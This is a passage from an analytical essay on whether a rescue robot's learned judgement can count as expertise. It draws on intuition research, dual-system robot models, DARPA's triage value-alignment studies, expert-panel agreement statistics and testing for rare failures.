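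Defenders of human judgement can accept most of this and keep their position, because an officer who judges every floor using the robot's measurements keeps practising the skill. Cummings cites an experiment in which one person coaching a team of search robots got results up to 50% better than the automation alone. But Bainbridge describes a study in which a computer's help made performance worse, because the operator made the decisions anyway and had to check the computer's as well. A fire service that wants its officers to decide should probably have the robot report how far each board sank, without adding a verdict for them to check.

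### What the taxonomy still predicts

Cummings's taxonomy is still a good guide to where a machine's judgement will fail. In the rabbit operations, the robot could make the movements but could not identify which ones the situation required. The Cruise car could brake and steer to the kerb, but did not infer that someone was underneath it. Both machines failed to recognise a situation, the kind of task where she expected automation to weaken.

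Cummings's task levels are a poorer guide to how far automation can go. She wrote that knowledge-based reasoning was beyond computers "for now", citing in part an image-recognition system with an accuracy of 15.8%. SRT-H has since chosen and corrected its own steps through a long stretch of surgery, though only on dead tissue. A task's level also doesn't determine whether it can be automated. Handling a needle is mostly a skill, supposedly the easiest kind of task to automate, yet the policy in *SurgVIL* nearly always failed when the tissue changed. Cummings could fairly reply that she plotted uncertainty separately for this reason and recommended automating skills only where uncertainty is low.

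The taxonomy also compares machines with human experts, who may not be available. Cummings attributes the loss of Air France flight 447 to pilots who lacked the knowledge or expertise to deal with conflicting airspeed readings. Rushby uses the same crash to argue for better automation. In the burnt house, Cummings's argument is a good reason to wait for a fire officer who has dealt with failed floors, if one can arrive in time, but a much weaker reason to prefer the judgement of whoever is operating the robot, who may lack that experience.

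## Whether learned intuition can count as expertise

Intuition here means fast judgement by recognising learned patterns. Applied to a robot, the word describes how its software works and doesn't imply that it has feelings. An experienced fire officer may know within seconds that a floor is unsafe but be unable to explain how she knows. A robot with a learned policy also turns sensor readings into a decision almost at once and gives no reasons, so anyone who trusts the officer's intuition might trust the robot's too. But some psychologists have spent decades showing that experts' intuitions are often poor, so they have reason to distrust both.

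### Intuition as recognition

Herbert Simon held that an expert's intuition comes from memory. A cue in the situation brings back stored information, which provides the answer. "Intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition," he wrote. Kahneman and Klein both accept this definition in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). On this account, a nurse who senses that a baby is gravely ill is doing the same kind of thing as a person who notices that a friend looks tired. Simon and William Chase estimated that a chess master can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, which take about a decade of serious play to acquire.

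In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein and two colleagues studied how fire commanders make decisions when they have no time to compare options. Most commanders thought of only one option, though the researchers had expected them to consider two. They recognised the type of situation, which suggested a course of action, and then imagined carrying it out. If they foresaw a problem, they changed the plan, and if they couldn't fix it, they moved on to the next most plausible option. Klein called this a recognition-primed decision. At the burnt house, a commander might think of taking the stretcher across the living room, picture 300 kilograms on the boards, and decide to use a window instead.

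The University of Oslo's *Humans have one characteristic that AI and robots are far from having* retells a story from Kahneman's book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* about a fire commander who suddenly ordered his crew out without knowing why. He later realised that the fire had been strangely quiet. It was burning underneath them, and the floor collapsed soon after they left.

One striking story is weak evidence, since nobody collects the stories of crews who left a sound floor for no reason. Research on nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit is more persuasive. The nurses could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't describe how. Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter interviewed them in detail about particular cases and identified a range of cues. Some had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite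 of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at another hospital confirmed the findings, which then became the basis of a training programme.

These cases give some support for counting a robot's learned intuition as expertise. They show that people can judge well without being able to give reasons, so the absence of reasons doesn't disqualify a learned policy. But the nurses' judgements could be compared with blood tests, and the fire commanders used both recognition and imagination, picturing the result of an action before committing to it. A policy that goes straight from camera image to movement doesn't do that.

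### When a formula beats the expert

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts' predictions with those of simple statistical formulas. Most of the experts were clinical psychologists, predicting outcomes such as academic success and reoffending. The formulas used only part of the information the experts had, yet they were more accurate in almost every study. A later review of 136 such studies, which Kahneman and Klein summarise, found that formulas did better in 63, experts did better in 8, and there was no difference in 65. The later review covered only predictions about people, mostly in psychology and medicine, so it isn't direct evidence about judgements made in burning buildings.

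*Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) tested whether a formula built only from an expert's judgements could be more accurate than the expert. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists looked at personality-test profiles of 861 patients and rated how likely each patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. Without using the patients' actual diagnoses, Goldberg then found the weighted sum of the 11 test scores that best reproduced each psychologist's ratings. Of the 29 formulas, 25 (86%) matched the diagnoses better than the psychologist whose ratings they were built from. When Goldberg built the formulas from a tenth of the profiles and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate in 72% of the comparisons.

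This can happen because people are inconsistent. A tired or distracted psychologist may rate the same profile differently on different days, whereas a formula always gives the same answer. A weighted sum also loses something, because it can't reproduce any skill the psychologist has in reading combinations of scores. Goldberg used an equation that separates the two effects. If accuracy is the correlation between the ratings and the true diagnoses, the formula's advantage over the psychologist is

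G·Rₑ(1 − Rₛ) − C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²).

Here G measures how closely the psychologist's weighting of the scores agrees with the best possible weighting, and Rₑ measures how well the best weighted sum predicts the diagnoses. Rₛ measures how well a weighted sum predicts the psychologist's own ratings, and C measures the useful skill that a weighted sum leaves out. For the typical psychologist, the formula gained about 0.07 in accuracy (0.68 × 0.46 × 0.23) and lost about 0.05 (0.08 × 0.89 × 0.64). It was therefore slightly more accurate than the psychologist, at 0.31 compared with 0.28.

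Both figures are low, and the best weighted sum reached only 0.46. The average rating of all 29 psychologists scored 0.35, and a formula copying that average did no better, at 0.33, because averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency. *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* reports that even formulas with crude weights, such as equal ones, predict numerical outcomes better than clinical intuition.

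A robot trained to copy fire officers resembles one of Goldberg's formulas, so it could in principle do better than the officers by leaving out their occasional lapses. But it would also copy any mistake they all make, such as expecting engineered joists to last as long as solid timber in a fire. We also can't assume that a learned policy is consistent, because some robot models start from random numbers each time they generate a movement and can respond differently to the same scene.

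### Kahneman and Klein's conditions

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career demonstrating errors in intuitive judgement, and Klein spent much of his studying its successes. They worked together for several years expecting to disagree, but mostly agreed about when to trust a professional's intuition.

Kahneman and Klein set two conditions for intuition to count as expertise. The environment must contain valid cues, meaning stable relationships between things a person could in principle identify and what happens next. The person must also have had an adequate opportunity to learn those cues, through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. Valid cues don't have to make the outcome certain. In poker, a skilled player still loses hands but makes better bets over time. Kahneman and Klein thought that medicine and firefighting offered fairly valid cues, and that the future prices of individual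 stocks offered practically none.

Kahneman and Klein's conditions also explain much of Meehl's evidence without implying that experts are foolish. When cues are weak, a formula is better than people are at finding them and uses them consistently, though its predictions are still often wrong. Formulas also outperform people when cues are very good, because people's attention lapses. In these comparisons, they found no clear case of clinicians missing a highly valid cue that the formula used.

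People can't tell from how certain they feel whether the conditions hold. In the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could foresee how each would perform. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless, but he still felt certain. He and Klein conclude that confidence is an unreliable guide because it depends largely on how well the available information fits together. Several weak clues that agree can make someone very confident. A robot's confidence estimate can have the same fault, but engineers can check it against past cases.

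Cokely and Feltz (2014), in *Expert intuition*, seem to disagree. They report that the intuitions of verified expert performers, meaning people who have repeatedly shown superior results on representative tasks, tend to be well calibrated. They find that experts who have the title but not these results have poorly calibrated intuitions. Both findings could be true if confidence is informative only in someone who has already proved good at the task.

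Professionals can also be skilled at one task and unskilled at a related one, a pattern Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. An auditor may be good at checking accounts receivable and poor at detecting fraud. She may not notice when she has moved from one task to the other, because she has been right so often about the accounts.

Feedback can even mislead the learner, and the psychologist Robin Hogarth calls environments in which this happens "wicked". His best-known example is an early twentieth-century doctor who intuitively predicted which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues but didn't wash his hands, so he infected the patients himself and appeared to be right.

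### Applying the conditions to the floor

Kahneman and Klein wrote about people and did not test whether their conditions apply to robots. Applying them to robots is still reasonable, because any learner, human or not, needs something to learn and a way to find out whether it has learned it.

It is uncertain whether the damage a robot can see predicts collapse. Kahneman and Klein thought it very likely that a burning building gives early signs that it is about to fall. But in tests by FSRI and by Madrzykowski and Kent, sagging did not predict floor collapse, and thermal imagers used from above detected little heat. A robot might find better cues in how a board responds to pressure or in combinations of weak signs that people miss. But more training won't help it use a cue it can't sense, such as the type of joist under a tiled floor.

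The robot's training must also have included collapses. If engineers burn 1,000 floors and 5% collapse, the robot has 50 collapses to learn from, or about eight for each of six types of construction. It also has 950 examples of floors that held, and could learn to recognise those very well without learning what a failing floor is like. People face the same difficulty. Kahneman and Klein mention firefighters in a skyscraper where the heat shielding on the structural supports had unexpected damage. Whatever their experience, these firefighters had had no opportunity to learn how such a building would behave.

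The feedback must also be accurate. If the training labels come from fire officers looking at photographs, the robot learns to predict the officers' opinions rather than which floors collapse. If the engineers load only the floors that the robot approves, it never learns which sound floors it wrongly rejected. The robot could also repeat the typhoid doctor's mistake. If it pressed hardest on the boards it considered doubtful and cracked some of them, it would record each cracked board as a correct warning.

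The table compares two of Kahneman and Klein's own examples with two judgements that the robot might make.

| Judgement | Are there valid cues? | Can the judge learn them? |
|---|---|---|
| A nurse detects infection in a newborn | Yes, as the interviews showed | Yes, she sees many sick infants, and tests soon show whether she was right |
| A trader picks an underpriced stock | Practically none, because the price already reflects public information | No amount of practice helps |
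| A robot chooses its next foothold | Yes, such as how far the board sinks under a test press | Yes, it can practise thousands of steps and get a result within seconds |
| A robot decides whether the floor will bear a stretcher party | Uncertain | Poorly, because collapses are rare and nobody tests most of the floors it rejects |

The last two rows are probably a case of fractionated expertise. Klein (2015), in *A naturalistic decision making perspective on studying intuitive decision making*, adds a reason to expect it: people judge a situation partly by what they themselves can do in it. Whether a window offers a burglar a way in depends on how tall and athletic he is. Similarly, a robot that learns from its own steps learns which floors will hold its weight, but not which will hold a stretcher party.

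Kahneman and Klein also list what organisations need before they replace human judgement with an algorithm, including a body of similar cases and a low likelihood that changing conditions will make the algorithm obsolete. Damaged floors don't meet either requirement well, since hardly any two are alike and builders keep changing how they construct floors.

Meeting the conditions would not prove that a robot was an expert. It would show that there was something to learn and that the robot had a chance to learn it, but a neural network can pick up the wrong cue even with good training. The conditions are most useful when the robot's record is short, because a hundred successful judgements are stronger evidence of expertise if we can explain how the robot could have learned to make them.

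### Robots with fast and slow parts

Many recent robot models combine a fast part and a slow part, and their designers often compare these with human thought. In the psychological terms that Kahneman's book made famous, System 1 thinking is automatic and almost effortless, while System 2 thinking, such as working out 17 × 24, is deliberate and takes effort. *From Machine Learning to Robotics* (2021) suggests that running a neural network is like an intuitive System 1 response. It proposes using slow, deliberate planning software as a teacher and training a network to imitate its answers quickly, much as practice makes a skill automatic.

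Nvidia's *GR00T N1* (2025) cites Kahneman as the inspiration for a model that controls humanoid robots. The model's System 2 interprets images and instructions 10 times a second, while its System 1 produces movements 120 times a second. In *VP-VLA* (2026), a "System 2 Planner" converts instructions into visual prompts that guide the part that acts.

In *Ground Slow, Move Fast*, Wei, Wan and colleagues (2025) report detailed results for DualVLN, a model of this kind that follows spoken-style directions through buildings. Twice a second, a large model that handles images and language uses the camera view and the instruction to pick a point in the image to head for. If it can't see a good one, it first turns the robot or tilts the camera. A smaller network then plots a path towards that point, updating it 30 times a second to avoid obstacles.

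In simulations of buildings it had not seen in training, DualVLN stopped within 3 metres of the goal in 64.3% of runs, compared with 56.9% for the best earlier method that used the same kind of camera input. When Wei and colleagues placed moving people along the route, DualVLN's success rate fell to 37.2% and the other method's to 31.4%. Their rates of collision with people were almost the same, at 35.4% and 36.4%. In a more realistic simulation of a walking humanoid, DualVLN reached the goal in 51.6% of runs and fell over in about 12%. It also did better than the methods Wei and colleagues compared it with on real robots in a hallway, a bedroom and an office, though they ran only 20 trials per setting.

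The fast network could compensate for small errors by the slow network, such as a target point on the edge of a chair. It couldn't correct a target that was far off or marked the wrong thing. If the slow network picked the wrong doorway, the fast network would take the robot smoothly through it. At the burnt house, the fast network might steer the robot around all the furniture but still take it across an unsafe floor.

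The comparison with human thinking is misleading about which part does the expert's job. When a fire commander senses that a house is dangerous, his fast, automatic thinking has interpreted the whole situation. In DualVLN, the slow model interprets and the fast one steers, so the closest equivalent of the commander's intuition is in the slow model, which is called System 2. System 2 is also a trained neural network and takes about 0.7 seconds to produce an output, so "slow" doesn't mean that it reasons carefully. *Video2Act* (2025) explains the split more practically, as a way to reduce the computing load of large models.

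Human System 2 also monitors intuitive judgements and can overrule them, although Kahneman and Klein note that people often don't do this. DualVLN's slow model sets targets for the fast one, but it doesn't check the fast model's judgement or imagine how a plan would turn out, which the fire commanders did. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), from Google DeepMind, comes somewhat closer to this kind of monitoring. One of its models divides a task into steps and checks that each has succeeded before starting the next. Its other model can write out its reasoning before it moves, which improved its progress on tasks with several steps. However, a check made after a step is complete can't prevent harm during that step, such as when the robot moves onto a weak floor.

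*Asynchronous Fast-Slow Vision-Language-Action Policies for Whole-Body Robotic Manipulation* (2025) points out that in most models with a fast and a slow part, the fast part can run only as quickly as the slow one. A person, by contrast, can pull her hand away from a flame without finishing a calculation first. DualVLN avoids the speed limit by running its two parts separately.

### Dreyfus, and what examples can teach

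The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that no set of rules could capture expertise. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), he and his brother Stuart described how people progress from novice to expert. Novices follow rules, such as "stay off a floor that sags", while experts respond to the whole situation and don't normally apply rules. Dreyfus also argued that a rule can't determine its own application. Somebody has to decide how much sagging counts, and whether it matters in a house whose floors have always sloped. Further rules for those decisions would raise the same problem, so at some point the expert must see what matters without relying on a rule.

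If Dreyfus is right, the plans and beliefs of an inspectable robot can't contain all of a fire officer's skill. A learned policy seems to escape his argument because it learns from examples, as the officer did, and nobody has to write the rules. Klein likewise describes expertise as mainly tacit knowledge, which is hard to put into words, and says people acquire it by building patterns through experience.

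Learning from examples answers only part of the objection. In a 1988 essay, the Dreyfus brothers accepted that neural networks don't need explicit rules, but doubted that networks would generalise as people do. Any set of examples is consistent with many ways of deciding which new cases resemble the old ones. A network trained on burnt floors might group them by colour, while a fire officer would group them by how they were built. Both could give the right answer for every floor in the training set but disagree about a new one.

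Some of the evidence also counts against Dreyfus. The psychologists in Goldberg's study believed that diagnosis depended on complicated patterns in the test scores, but a weighted sum of 11 numbers usually outperformed them. The neonatal nurses' knowledge was also easier to put into words than it first seemed, since researchers could turn much of it into lessons for new nurses. Dreyfus may still be right that no list of rules is complete, but a partial list could still do better than an inconsistent expert or help a beginner.

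Some researchers deny that robots have any intuition yet. Marieke van Otterdijk, who studies how to give it to them at the University of Oslo, says in the university's article that most human decisions are intuitive and that robots can't do anything similar. She describes robots' decision-making as rigid and based on algorithms that look for logical solutions, whereas human intuition is quick, associative and partly emotional. Her description fits robots that follow written plans better than those that use learned policies, which work largely by association. By Simon's definition, a network that recognises a weak floor from learned patterns has the relevant kind of intuition, even without emotion. Van Otterdijk's point about rigidity is stronger, because a fire officer who meets something strange can draw on a lifetime of experience outside firefighting.

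People use the term "artificial intuition" for different things, so it doesn't settle whether learned intuition can count as expertise. Some computer scientists apply it to programs that search networks of linked concepts for new connections, which has little to do with a robot judging a floor.

Van Otterdijk also doubts that every robot should have intuition, even if engineers can provide it. She asks what a robot should do if someone collapses after saying they don't want help. A learned policy might recognise the situation instantly and do what most people in its training examples did, which was probably to help. But those examples wouldn't show whether this person's wishes should come first.

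## How to test a judgement when experts disagree

Experienced medics could disagree about whether to treat someone who collapses after refusing help. Engineers can't score a robot's decision for accuracy in such a case, because they have no agreed right answer to compare it with.

Some disagreements can be settled by evidence. If two fire officers disagree about whether the living-room floor will bear 300 kilograms, engineers can load it and find out. But if the officers agree on how likely it is that the second voice is real and still disagree about whether the robot should leave the first casualty, finding a second casualty later won't settle the dispute, because it is about priorities.

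Many disagreements between experts mix facts with priorities. Two medics may both want to save as many lives as possible but choose different patients, because only one thinks an abdominal wound is survivable. A tester can give them the same survival estimates and ask them to choose again. If they now choose alike, they disagreed about facts, and engineers can check the robot's own estimates against what happens to patients. If they still choose differently, they disagree about priorities, and testers have no right answer to compare the robot's choice with.

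### DARPA's In the Moment programme

DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced a programme on this problem, called In the Moment, in *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022). It began with battlefield triage, deciding which casualties to treat first. Medical imaging inspired the programme. Radiologists often draw different boundaries around the same organ, so engineers compare a boundary drawn by software with the full range of the radiologists' boundaries. If it falls within that range, they consider the software comparable to a person.

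A patient's organ has a real edge, even if nobody can see exactly where it is, but there may be no equivalent fact about which triage priorities are correct. The programme described in *DARPA’s In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) therefore tries to match software to a particular person's priorities, then tests whether that person is more willing to delegate decisions to the software. Turek defines trust as this willingness, which Lee and See would count as an intention that trust helps to produce.

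DARPA assigned different teams to measure people, build software and run the evaluation, according to its *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* (2023). The evaluation team's slides, *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making* (McVay, de Visser and colleagues), also list researchers from the other teams, so the evaluation wasn't fully independent. The evaluation team tested four attributes, which describe what a person gives weight to in a difficult decision.

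| Attribute | What it measures | A choice that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Merit focus | How far someone prioritises patients by their moral responsibility for the situation | Whether to treat a bomber or his less badly injured victim first |
| Affiliation focus | How far someone prioritises patients close to their own military unit | Whether to treat a comrade or a stranger first |
| Personal safety | How far someone puts their own safety first when there is danger | Whether to reach a casualty under fire or wait |
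| Search or stay | How far someone prioritises looking for more patients over treating those already found | Whether to follow the second voice in the burnt house |

### From a person's choices to the software's

People can't always say how much weight they give to such things, so the researchers infer it from their choices. Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, describe the method for two earlier attributes, the number of lives saved and the quality of life survivors can expect. Participants took psychological tests and then worked through triage scenarios that stopped at difficult choices. Someone who gives high priority to the number of lives saved might treat several moderately injured patients instead of one severely wounded one. Cohn and colleagues estimated that an accurate profile would require 30 to 50 choices per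 person in each scenario. They used far fewer and statistically smoothed the answers into a distribution.

Other researchers then steer a large language model towards the profile. *Large Language Model Regression for Fine-grained and Aligned Decision-Making in Medical Triage* (Adams, Veenhuis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a medic with two patients: a soldier from her own unit with internal injuries, and an enemy with a severe thigh wound. The language model rates from 0 to 100 how strongly each choice would favour the medic's own side, giving 100 for treating the soldier and 0 for treating the enemy. The software then selects the patient whose score is closer to the person's profile, so it would select the soldier for a profile of 90 and the enemy for a profile of 20.

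For several attributes, Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*, use the straight-line distance between an option's scores and the target. With scores s₁ and s₂ and targets t₁ and t₂, the distance is

√((s₁ − t₁)² + (s₂ − t₂)²).

Suppose the target is 0.8 for merit and 0.2 for affiliation. An option that scores 0.9 on both is 0.71 away from the target, and one that scores 0.4 for merit and 0.1 for affiliation is 0.41 away. The software therefore selects the second option, although the first is much closer to the target on merit.

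This design has an advantage over the driving models whose written reasons sometimes had little effect on their path, because its scores determine the choice and an inspector can repeat the arithmetic. The model also writes a reason before it gives each score, but nothing guarantees that the reason produced the score.

Steering can push a model towards either high or low levels of an attribute. In *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024) tested an earlier method on 62 written scenarios, steering the model by describing the desired attribute in its instructions. Without steering, a version of Llama 2 (a model from 2023) matched high and low targets about half the time each. With steering and repeated sampling, it matched high targets 83% of the time and low targets 86% of the time.

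### Scoring the match

The simplest alignment score is 1 minus the gap between the target and the average value of the software's choices, both measured on a scale from 0 to 1. If the target is 0.9 and the choices average 0.6, the score is 0.7. But very different choices can have the same average. Someone who always takes a middling option (0.5) has the same average as someone who alternates between the extremes (0 and 1), even though they would never make the same choice.

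Cohn and colleagues therefore compared whole distributions, using a measure called Jensen–Shannon divergence. For distributions P and Q, with M as their average, it is

H(M) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q),

where H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. In the example, H(P) is 0 bits for the person who always takes the middle, H(Q) is 1 bit for the one who alternates, and H(M) is 1.5 bits. The divergence is 1 bit, the largest possible value, so this measure treats the two people as completely different. The change made a practical difference. With single-number targets, alignment scores had typically stayed between 0.3 and 0.5 out of 1, even for decisions that the researchers had designed to match perfectly.

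### Whether alignment predicts trust

In the studies that Cohn and colleagues describe, participants saw the decisions of anonymous decision-makers, without knowing whether they were people or software. They rated how much they trusted each one and how willing they would be to delegate to it. In a trial with 32 medics, doctors, nurses and paramedics, their alignment with a decision-maker didn't significantly predict trust. The researchers thought this was because each profile was based on too few choices and the scenarios gave people too little information. They then added an estimate of injury severity for each patient, which would also have reduced disagreement about the facts.

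In the next study, alignment predicted trust for the number of lives saved but not for quality of life. The researchers then developed a new measure of the attributes and applied it to the same data, and alignment predicted trust for both. This result is weaker evidence than a new trial would provide, because they changed the measure after seeing where the old one failed.

McVay and colleagues report clearer results for the four attributes in the table. They recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division, 52 of them combat medics, and analysed results from 64. Each participant made triage choices, which the researchers used to identify the software targets most and least like that person. The participant then rated decisions by software steered to each of these targets and by an unsteered baseline.

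Alignment predicted trust, with statistically significant correlations of r = .22 for single attributes and r = .23 for several together. However, alignment accounted for only about 5% of the variance in trust ratings (0.22² ≈ 0.048).

Yet when participants had to choose between the aligned software and the baseline, they chose the aligned software 85% of the time. These results are compatible. Suppose one medic rates everything between 2 and 3 out of 5 and another rates everything between 4 and 5. This difference adds a lot of variance unrelated to alignment, but both medics may still prefer the aligned software when they compare it directly with the baseline. The 85% is therefore good evidence of a preference. But the baseline was an unsteered language model, so the result doesn't show that medics would choose the software over another medic.

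The researchers also report that the profiles predicted what people did in a less constrained virtual-reality exercise, including the order in which they treated casualties and their decisions about evacuation. The slides don't give the size of these effects.

### Agreement with someone who may be wrong

None of these decision-makers was a robot. Most were language models, and Cohn and colleagues also used a program that retrieved and adapted earlier triage decisions. The scenarios gave the software information about each casualty, whereas a rescue robot would have to find the casualties and assess their injuries through smoke. *An AI ethics framework for a trustworthy autonomous drone system* describes a British project that is closer to that task. The project aims to use drones with thermal cameras to locate injured soldiers and collect their vital signs.

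More seriously, agreeing with a person doesn't make a decision right. Two officers may agree that a tiled floor on burning joists is safe, but it will still collapse under them. Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, asked 263 civilians with no medical training to make triage decisions and then judge an AI's. The odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as great when the AI had made the same choice as the participant. The participants had no expertise for the AI to match, so their higher trust reflected only agreement.

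People can also think a robot that adopts their values improves the team's performance when it doesn't. *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction (2023)* reports two experiments in which a person and a robot searched a town for threats. When the robot started without a good estimate of the person's values, learning and adopting them led to high trust and made people think the team did better, but the team's measured performance stayed the same. When the robot started with a good estimate, personalising it further had no apparent benefit, even for trust.

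*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that a decision to delegate should weigh an AI system's values against its accuracy and the actions open to it. Suppose one robot shares an officer's priorities in 95% of cases and assesses casualties correctly in 70%, while a second shares her priorities in 80% and assesses casualties correctly in 95%. If the two kinds of error are independent, the first robot gets both right about 67% of the time and the second 76%. The officer should probably choose the second, although the first would score higher on a test based on written scenarios.

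Some of the attributes are also ethically contested. In an example from *ALIGN (2025)*, software steered towards merit first treats the person who tried to stop a thief, although the thief's injuries are worse. Many people would object to a medic who did this, and more would object to one who favoured their own unit. The scenario with the enemy soldier includes an instruction to treat American and non-American casualties neutrally. The unsteered model cited that rule and treated the enemy, while the software steered to a profile of 90 matched the person by breaking the rule and treating the medic's comrade.

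Cohn and colleagues warn that personalisation could amplify individual biases, for instance by giving patients with severe disabilities a lower priority, and say it must stay within limits set by medical doctrine and ethics. This is the right principle, but the distance formula doesn't enforce it. A designer would have to add a step that removes forbidden options before the software compares the rest. The software would then use personal priorities only to choose between options the rules allow, which is also where reasonable experts are most likely to differ.

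### The second phase

DARPA originally planned to move on to mass-casualty triage. According to *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, by Kitware, one of the companies building the software, the second phase began in April 2025 and extends the work to cybersecurity. The software there has to balance keeping data confidential and accurate with keeping systems available. The aim is for people to delegate such decisions to the software without supervising it.

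Kitware gives two versions of the target. In one, the preference for aligned software over a baseline should rise from 60% to 85%. In the other, from *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026), the same percentages refer to the share of human decisions that people delegate to AI. A medic could prefer the aligned software in every comparison and still make every decision herself, so meeting the first target would be little evidence of meeting the second. Kitware's view of medical AI is also more cautious than the programme's aim. Its *When Resources Are Limited and Stakes Are High* (2026) recommends that a human always be able to override the system.

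### Expert panels

A fire service could instead show a panel of officers the same cases as the robot and measure how often they all agree. Raw agreement can mislead. Suppose two officers each choose "search" over "stay" in 80 of 100 cases, and agree with each other in 74. If they had chosen independently at those rates, they would still have agreed in about 68, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, measures how far agreement exceeds chance:

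κ = (0.74 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.19.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so these officers agree much less than 74% suggests. It would be unreasonable to fail a robot for disagreeing with them about as often as they disagree with each other.

Treating the panel's majority answer as the right one can make a robot look more expert than the panel's members when it has only learned which answer is popular. Suppose ten officers split six to four in every case, with different officers in the minority each time. A robot that always follows the majority agrees with 60% of the panel, while the average officer agrees with only 47% of her colleagues.

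Majority preferences can even be inconsistent. Suppose three officers rank casualties A, B and C for treatment. One ranks them A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two of the three would treat A before B, two would treat B before C, and two would treat C before A. A robot that copied the majority on each pair would have no consistent order for treating all three. Matching a single person avoids this problem if that person's own priorities are consistent, which is a point in favour of DARPA's approach.

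### Blind comparison and scoring the process

In a blind comparison, judges see decisions by people and machines without knowing which is which, so they can't mark the machine down for being a machine. DARPA's original plan included decisions by a human triage professional for this purpose, but McVay and colleagues' slides compare only versions of the software. Dstl, Britain's defence laboratory, ran a similar trial in October 2025. Military medics reviewed an AI "medic" and decided whether they would delegate to it, learning only afterwards that it was AI. Dstl's account, *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* (March 2026), gives no results.

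For the burnt house, engineers could record the decisions that fire officers and the robot make from the same sensor data, then ask other officers to judge which they would rather follow. An even split wouldn't necessarily mean that the robot was as good as the officers, because half the judges might always prefer it for sharing their priorities while the other half always rejected it. Judges should therefore write down their own choice first, so that the engineers can check whether they ever prefer a different one. If they never do, the comparison is just another measure of agreement.

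Another approach is to score how the robot reached its decision. Officers who disagree about whether to search or stay may still agree that the robot should have listened again for the second voice and checked that the casualty was breathing. The scorer should look at what the robot measured, since its written reasons may not have influenced what it did.

Engineers can also test the robot by changing one detail of a case at a time. If the robot stays with a casualty in a blue coat, it should stay with the same casualty in a red one. If it leaves to follow a faint voice, it should also leave when the voice is louder and everything else is the same. Experts can disagree about the right decision and still use these tests, as long as they agree on which details matter. The tests can't detect a robot that consistently gives too little weight to people's suffering.

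### A rover that chooses its own rocks

NASA's Curiosity rover on Mars has been tested against priorities that people set in advance. It carries ChemCam, an instrument that fires a laser at a rock and analyses the light to find out what the rock contains. Signals take too long to reach Earth for scientists to pick every target themselves, so since 2016 a program called AEGIS has picked some of them. The scientists specify the kind of target they want, and AEGIS looks for such targets in the rover's camera images, chooses one and has ChemCam measure it.

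*AEGIS Autonomous Targeting for ChemCam on Mars Science Laboratory* (Francis, Estlin and colleagues, 2017) reported that the rover's targeting program chose the most desired kind of material more than 93% of the time over 2.5 kilometres of new terrain, compared with an expected rate of about 24% without it. Geologists may disagree about which rocks are most worth studying, but the test didn't require them to agree, because once the team had stated its preference, whether the rover had hit the right material was a question of fact.

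A fire service could do the same by deciding its priorities before the robot goes in and testing how reliably the robot follows them. But a poor choice of rock loses the mission only a measurement, and scientists can describe a rock by features such as its size and brightness. The fire service would have to state how likely it must be that the second voice is real before the robot leaves a frightened person alone, and its officers may disagree about that too.

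## Whether test results hold in conditions the robot has not met

Even when everyone agrees on the right answers, a robot's score depends on which cases the testers choose. Suppose the rescue robot judges 98% of clear floors correctly and 70% of ambiguous ones. If 5% of the floors in a test are ambiguous, it scores

0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 70% = 96.6%.

At a disaster site where 60% of the floors are ambiguous, the same robot can expect to score

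0.40 × 98% + 0.60 × 70% = 81.2%.

Its error rate is more than five times as high, although nothing about the robot has changed.

An engineer should report accuracy on clear and ambiguous floors separately, not just the overall 96.6%, so that an operator who knows the mix at a new site can work out what to expect there. She should also test a higher proportion of ambiguous floors than the robot would normally meet. In a test of 1,000 floors with the original mix, only 50 would be ambiguous, and 35 correct judgements out of 50 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 55% to 82%.

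This calculation assumes that the ambiguous floors at the site are like those in the test. If the testers used smoke to make floors hard to judge, but at the site the cause is water from the hoses, the 70% may be wrong too.

### Searching for rare failures

Testers can report results only for conditions they have tried, so they look for ways to find failures nobody thought of. One way is to generate random scenarios in a simulator, varying the age of the fire, the furniture and the noise in the sensors. This is simple, but it finds rare failures slowly. If one scenario in 100,000 makes the robot fail, a tester who runs 10,000 has only about a 10% chance of seeing a failure.

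A guided search uses a measure of risk to choose which scenario to test next. In driving, the measure might be how hard the car has to brake to avoid a collision. The search changes another car's speed or position slightly, keeps the change if the car being tested has to brake harder, and repeats. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (Zhou, 2025) applied a guided search to Apollo, Baidu's driving software, using scenarios reconstructed from real crashes. The search covered 84% of the safety-critical scenarios, substantially more than random testing did. A tester can calculate such a percentage only for a defined set of scenarios, so it doesn't mean the search found 84% of everything that could go wrong on a road.

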